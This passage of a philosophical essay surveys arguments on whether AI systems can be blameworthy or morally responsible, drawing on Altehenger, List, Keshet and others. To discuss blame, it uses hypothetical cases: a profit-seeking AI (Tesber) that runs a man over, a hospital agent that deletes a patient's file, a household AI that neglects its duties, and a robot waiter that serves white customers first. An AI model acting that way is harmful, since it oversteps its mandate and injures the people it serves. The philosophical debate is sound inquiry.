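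In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) use these cases to argue that an AI system can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. They adopt Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's view that to care about something is to desire it for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy for an act if it comes from a desire for something bad or from the lack of a desire for something good. Travis runs the man over because he has no desire to avoid killing people. Tesber also lacks this desire, so if the lack makes Travis ruthless, it seems to make Tesber ruthless too.

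The argument depends on Tesber having desires, and Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber has them on most theories of desire. On the most common theory, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber does whatever it calculates will bring in money. Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory defines desire in terms of learning. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella, and she smiles when he steps back at the right moment. If her smile sets off a signal in his brain that makes him more likely to repeat the step, then he wants her to smile. Many AI systems learn from rewards in a similar way. The theory that ties desire to feelings is harder for Tesber to satisfy, but Altehenger and colleagues think the question is open even there.

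Tesber's lack of a desire to avoid killing people must also explain what it did. Crops may fail because it didn't rain, but nobody would say they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth, although that would also have saved them. The difference seems to be that it could easily have rained. Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber could just as easily have had the desire, because its programmers could have given it one.

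Toddlers and dogs also lack sophisticated moral desires, but Altehenger and colleagues argue that this doesn't make them blameworthy. Biology prevents a toddler from having such desires, so their absence doesn't explain what she does. By the same reasoning, if a man is callous because of a brain abnormality that no upbringing could have overcome, his callousness doesn't explain his cruelty. Yet Altehenger and colleagues want to allow that people with psychopathy can be blameworthy in this sense. It is also strange that Tesber should be open to blame because engineers could easily have built it differently, since that sounds more like a reason to blame the engineers.

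They also reply that it wouldn't matter much if toddlers were blameworthy in this sense, because this kind of blame is so mild. It consists of judging that an agent is, say, selfish, and disapproving of what it did. It involves no resentment and does not imply that the agent deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. This makes their conclusion easier to accept, but it also makes blame look like a bad grade again, because calling Tesber ruthless doesn't yet demand anything of it.

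Even the mild judgement that Tesber is ruthless may be too strong. Travis sees a man and decides that his life doesn't count, whereas Tesber may represent the man only as an obstacle, without judging whose interests matter. Altehenger and colleagues avoid claiming that AI systems can make such judgements, and they would say that indifference is enough. But "ruthless" usually describes someone who understands that there is something to be merciful about, so it is hard to see why the word fits a system that is merely indifferent.

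The argument is also harder to apply to language model agents. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, having a desire means having a learning system that responds to rewards. Since a model's weights normally don't change in use, the model might have had desires during training but none by the time it deletes a patient's file. The theory based on dispositions avoids this problem, but it requires the agent to pursue something fairly steadily, and some agents' choices change with the wording of their task.

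### What blame could still do

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what blame is good for and whether blaming AI systems could serve the same purposes. They don't assume that such systems are blameworthy. The table summarises their answers.

| What blame can do | Could it do this with an AI system? |
|---|---|
| Make a wrongdoer suffer | Probably not, and Altehenger and Menges doubt that this is valuable anyway |
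| Change the wrongdoer's behaviour | Yes, if the system can learn from blame or engineers use the blame to correct it |
| Start a moral conversation | Perhaps not with the system, but people can discuss what it did with one another |
| Protest | Yes, whether or not the system understands |
| Show what the person blaming stands for | Yes, since victims and bystanders can see it |
| Adjust a relationship | Yes, since users can trust the system less or stop relying on it |

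Suppose a robot waiter serves white customers before everyone else. A diner who objects out loud stands up for the people kept waiting and shows them that she is on their side, even if the robot can't hear her. Altehenger and Menges conclude that people have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

One objection is that blame can be useful without being fitting, so the usefulness of blaming AI systems wouldn't show that they are responsible. According to Herodotus, the Persian king Xerxes had the sea whipped after a storm destroyed his bridge. The whipping may have shown his soldiers how determined he was, even though the sea hadn't wronged him.

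Altehenger and Menges reply that blame probably doesn't hurt an AI system, so the argument from fairness gives no reason to avoid blaming one. But people who blame an AI system could still misjudge what it did, and Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming it would be fully appropriate only if it were blameworthy.

Protesting and showing what one stands for require nothing from the target, so directing them at an AI system doesn't show that it is a participant. Adjusting a relationship looks more promising, because the system is at least a party to the relationship. Altehenger and Menges borrow this idea from T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone means changing one's attitudes towards them because they have damaged the relationship. They imagine an AI system that plans the work of a household's staff but begins to neglect the plans and search the internet for bargains instead. The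 family stops relying on it, much as they would with a careless butler. But people also stop relying on an umbrella that leaks. For this to be blame, the family would need to think that the system had let them down, and the example doesn't show that they would be right.

### Being held responsible and being responsible

The philosopher Daniel Tigard puts more weight on what people do. His *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) uses Watson's and Shoemaker's distinctions between kinds of responsibility to show how people might hold AI systems responsible in some ways but not others. Attributability is the hardest kind for a machine to meet. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Tigard has treated talk of a machine's "not caring" as a metaphor. Answerability is easier, because engineers can design systems that explain their behaviour to users. People could also hold a system to account by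 giving it feedback that makes it behave better, although Tigard notes that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system more intelligent than humans. He grants that this falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another.

Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, objects that being held responsible is not the same as being responsible. Imagine the police arrest you on holiday in China and accuse you of spying. They ask where a secret briefcase is, and you truthfully say you don't know, but a real spy would say the same. State television broadcasts the story and over a billion people blame you, yet you still don't know where the briefcase is. Champagne thinks robots are in a similar position, because they lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, however many people blame them.

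Champagne's other main example supports his argument less well. A woman in Quebec worked as a nurse for twenty years without a nursing degree. Champagne says people cared whether she was a real nurse, even if nobody could show that she had done the job badly. But whether someone is a real nurse depends on whether an official body has licensed her, so here other people's practices do settle the facts.

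In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) defends the priority of human attitudes and practices. He also uses one of Champagne's remarks against him. Champagne writes that someone whom a jury has found guilty "is (and thus was) guilty", which sounds as though the verdict made the person guilty. Champagne presumably means that if the verdict is sound, the person was already guilty.

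The spy example shows that blaming someone can't give her a mental state she lacks, so Tigard can't infer that an AI system is responsible from the fact that people could treat it that way. The example leaves open whether human practices help determine which mental states matter. They may, if De Mesel is right to separate the conditions of responsibility from the reasons people care about them. But Champagne still needs to show that AI systems lack the relevant states. He points out that the parts of a robot that produce convincing explanations may not be the parts that control its behaviour. This is a good reason to distrust a robot's account of its motives, but it doesn't show that no machine could have motives.

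### Companies and AI systems

The philosopher Christian List starts with conditions that any agent would have to meet. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, sets out three, which build on his earlier work with Philip Pettit:

- Moral agency. The agent acts intentionally, can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and can let those judgements guide it.
- Relevant information. The agent has the information it needs to make such judgements, or can reasonably get it.
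- Free choice. The agent has the freedom and control that the choice requires.

List thinks an agent that meets all three conditions is fit to be held responsible, and none of them requires a human body. His main example is the company that ran the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy throughout, but nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks the company itself could have been at fault.

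This makes sense only if a company can make decisions that aren't just those of its members. Suppose three directors will let a ferry sail if the crew is trained, the doors are sound and the timetable is realistic. The first director doubts the crew, the second doubts the doors and the third doubts the timetable. They vote on each condition separately, and each condition passes by two votes to one, so the ferry sails although none of the directors thinks it should.

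In a 2021 paper on group agency and artificial intelligence, List argues that AI systems above a certain level of autonomy are, like companies, new agents, distinct from the people who design and own them. In one way they are more independent than companies, because a company can't act unless some of its members do. Designers help shape an AI system, as parents help shape their children, and people don't normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do. According to Altehenger and Menges, List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet the conditions for responsibility, though he sees serious technical obstacles.

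Some writers argue for holding AI systems responsible because they worry about responsibility gaps, in which an AI system does something for which a human being would have been to blame, but no human being is fully responsible for it. If the designers, owners and users were all careful, the system may seem to be the only one left to blame. List warns against this inference in the case of groups. If a crowd crushes someone in an unforeseeable accident, wanting a culprit doesn't make the crowd responsible. The same must be true of AI systems, so the case for their responsibility depends on whether they meet the conditions for it.

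The comparison with companies is weakest on the first condition, because a company can rely on its members' moral judgement, whereas an AI system working alone has to judge for itself. So the example of companies shows that responsibility isn't limited to individual human beings, but gives little reason to think that a particular AI system qualifies.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) examines the third condition more closely. He says that an agent has free will if it acts intentionally, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls what it does through states such as beliefs and goals. He tests whether a system meets these requirements by asking whether its behaviour is best explained by viewing it as an agent that makes choices. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation is simpler and just as good, but a complex AI system might pass.

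Fischer and Ravizza would drop the requirement that an agent have alternatives because of cases like that of Jones and Black. But List agrees with them that free will in this sense is not enough for moral responsibility. He thinks that great apes probably have it, but that non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought. If he is right, showing that the hospital's agent freely chose to delete the file would not be enough to show that it is morally responsible for doing so.

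### Is sampling choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models choose anything. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can have commitments is morally responsible.
2. To have commitments, an agent needs mental states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Language models have no such states and can't take their outputs as their own.
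4. So language models are not morally responsible, although people can judge their outputs to be right or wrong.

Keshet compares a model with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but hasn't made a mistake, whereas someone who wrongly believes there is a dog in the yard has made one.

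His title refers to how models produce text. At each step, the model gives every possible next piece of text a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks one piece at random according to them. If piece *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*) over all possible pieces *j*.

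Suppose the hospital's agent is about to write either "delete" or "keep", with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "delete" rises to about 84%. At a temperature of 2, it falls to about 60%. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent becomes almost certain to write "delete".

Random sampling can't be what rules out an AI model's responsibility. Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice. If a man rolls a die to decide whether to keep a promise, the result of the roll isn't his choice. But an agent whose behaviour involves a random draw may still be able to choose. The software can also remove the randomness by always taking the likeliest option, and Keshet wouldn't count the model as responsible then either.

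What sets the probabilities of an AI agent's words matters more than the random draw among them. Suppose an agent deciding whether to delete a patient's file reads that the patient is waiting for an operation, and the chance of "delete" falls from 70% to 1%. The agent has then responded to a reason before the software draws a word. It has not if the chance stays at 70% whatever it reads about the patient. When the chances are close to even, luck affects which word comes out, and an archivist might do better to complain about how ready the agent was to delete the file than about its choice to do so.

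List's account of free will suggests another reply to Keshet, whom List doesn't discuss. A description of a person's firing neurons wouldn't mention choices either. List thinks that a system can follow fixed rules at the level of its circuits and still have several options open to it at the level of its beliefs and goals. If the higher-level description explains more, it is the one to use in deciding whether the system has choices. Similarly, something at a higher level could control what a model does even though the model draws its words one at a time. Keshet would answer that a useful description of a model can't make its states mean anything to the model. List agrees that a system isn't an agent just because it is useful to describe it as one, but he treats the description's usefulness as evidence that the system is an agent.

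Keshet also argues that because developers train models to predict the next piece of text, the models learn statistical patterns and not what words mean. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) that accurate beliefs about the world might help a system predict text. Evolution similarly favoured people who had more surviving children, but it still produced people who care about whether a theorem is true. Whether models have such beliefs about the world is then largely a question for experiments.

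Keshet's argument is more persuasive on ownership of one's views. In one conversation, a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, without any attempt to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but someone committed to a view treats a contradiction as his own problem. If Hugh told Carla that confidences don't matter, she could remind him of what he said when someone betrayed his own, and he would have to give up one of the two claims or explain the difference.

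Current agents often have no access to what they said in other conversations, so they can't treat it as something they have to deal with. Keshet presents this as a result of how the models work, but it seems to depend at least partly on the software around them. Suppose an agent with a reliable memory commits on Monday to checking the waiting list before deleting anything. On Thursday it notices that it is about to break this commitment and stops for that reason. It would be doing much of what people do when they stand by a commitment. Keshet could say that the commitment still meant nothing to the agent, which would reopen the dispute between Véliz and Semler.

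### Designed to be that way

Even if an AI system has goals and acts on them, someone else gave it those goals. Suppose neuroscientists secretly alter a kind taxi driver while he sleeps, and he wakes up caring only about profit. Many people would hesitate to blame him for what he did the next day. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019), whose argument Altehenger and colleagues discuss, think all robots are in the driver's position. Engineers give robots goals and values that the robots can't get rid of, so those goals and values are "necessarily manipulated".

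The argument relies on the idea that an agent must own the process that produces its actions. Fischer and Ravizza defend a condition of this kind, on which a person must have made the process his own by taking responsibility for it. A process that responds to reasons isn't enough, because neuroscientists could have installed it in his head. People usually take responsibility while growing up, by coming to see that their choices affect the world and accepting that others may fairly resent or thank them for those choices. They must also base this view of themselves on appropriate evidence. The altered driver took responsibility for his old way of making decisions, but not for the new one.

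Fischer and Ravizza's condition would be hard for a language model to meet. A developer can train a model to write that it takes responsibility for its actions, but then its acceptance of responsibility is just another trait the developer gave it. To meet the condition, the model would have to accept responsibility because it had learned something about its conduct and the effects of that conduct.

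Altehenger and colleagues reply that history doesn't matter for attributability. A ruthless man is ruthless whether a bad childhood or evil neuroscientists made him so. His history may make it unfair to sanction him, but it doesn't make the description false. This is a good defense of their modest claim, but it leaves open whether a designed agent could be accountable.

A more general reply is that other people and forces shape human beings too. Nobody chooses her genes, her parents or the desires she is born with. Altehenger and colleagues note that people later acquire new desires by learning, and that some AI systems can too. If a history like this doesn't stop people from becoming responsible, it is hard to see why being designed should always stop machines from becoming so.

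Parents have much less control over a child's values than a developer has over a model's training. But the altered driver is also a poor comparison for a new machine. People hesitate to blame him partly because he had a different character the day before and so "wasn't himself", whereas a newly designed agent has no earlier character to override.

One could also deny that developers have so much control. A developer who rewards some replies over others doesn't specify each of the model's dispositions, and some may be surprising. List imagines AI systems that evolve in an artificial environment with no human designer. These cases weaken the claim that every robot has the character someone planned for it, but an unplanned trait isn't more fully the agent's own. If the neuroscientists had made the driver greedy by accident, he would have had no more say in it.

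A better test is whether the agent can examine and change the values it starts with. Hakli and Mäkelä rightly emphasize this when they say that robots can't shed theirs. A person brought up to despise foreigners can come to see that he was wrong and remain changed. A user may argue a model out of a prejudice in one conversation, but the next conversation starts with the same weights and probably the same prejudice. Such a model is in some ways like JoJo, except that it may fully understand the criticism each time.

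### Whom people blame

Psychologists and computer scientists have asked members of the public whom they blame when machines do harm. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

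Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments, with 200 participants each, on bail decisions made by people or AI systems. Participants blamed the two about equally for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions. But they gave people more responsibility for fulfilling a duty or achieving a result.

People do sometimes blame machines, and whom they blame depends on who made the mistake and on what the researcher means by responsibility. They may also blame a machine without thinking of it as a free agent. List cites work by Astobiza (2024), which found that the public broadly does not believe that AI systems have free will.

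Such experiments can show how people assign blame and what affects it, but not whether the blame is fitting. Someone who says that a bail algorithm is "to blame" may mean that it caused the harm, that it has a serious fault or that it wronged the defendant. Even if everyone meant that it wronged the defendant, they could be mistaken, as the billion people who blame the tourist are. The results matter more on Tigard's view, because he thinks responsibility is found primarily in the practices of a moral community. But he would still need to know whether people would stand by their answers after learning how the system worked. A participant might, for example, withdraw her blame on learning that a clerk had entered the wrong date of birth.

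### Shielding the makers

Suppose the hospital tells the patient whose file disappeared that its AI agent has admitted fault and apologised. She might reasonably suspect that the managers are using the agent to avoid blame. Perhaps they let it delete records without testing it first, or the developer ignored reports of earlier deletions.

Altehenger and Menges take this worry seriously and make three replies. First, the benefits of blaming an AI system give people only some reason to do it, which the danger of letting a company off may outweigh. Second, sometimes no human being is to blame, so there is nobody to shield. Third, they think it may sometimes be worth blaming the system even though someone else is at fault. If the robot waiter insults a customer, the other diners may want to support him at once, before they can find the engineer.

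The last reply is the least convincing, because the diners could support the customer by telling him that the restaurant should be ashamed of its robot. The second is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a company has a strong incentive to claim that nobody was at fault, and an agent that readily accepts blame makes that claim easier to believe.

Still, blaming the agent doesn't logically reduce anyone else's blame. If two men push a third off a bridge, neither is less to blame because the other helped. Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber's designers or users may be blameworthy as well. List's work on groups suggests how to divide the questions, since he distinguishes those who carry out a group's actions, those who authorise them and those who design the organisation. In the hospital, one could ask separately about the employee who gave the agent its instructions, the managers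 who approved its use and the developer who built it. None of them could answer a complaint about their own conduct by saying that the agent was responsible for deleting the file.

Keshet reaches a simpler result by leaving all responsibility with designers, users and institutions, which would make it harder for a company to use an agent as a scapegoat. But the danger to the patient isn't a reason to think the agent lacks any particular capacity, just as the possible harm to wolves isn't a reason to doubt that they can do wrong. A company could also misuse Keshet's view by describing the deletion as an unforeseeable fault in a tool.

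Victims may be able to get compensation before anyone settles whether AI systems can be responsible. Altehenger and Menges report that List suggests backing an AI system's responsibility with assets, guarantees or insurance, so that victims can get paid. List has also proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is designed to be moral or someone has agreed to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that agreements to transfer liability can fill the gaps only by relying on rules about group responsibility that can be justified without mentioning AI. If he is right, the hospital could owe the patient money under much the same rules whether or not its agent could wrong her.
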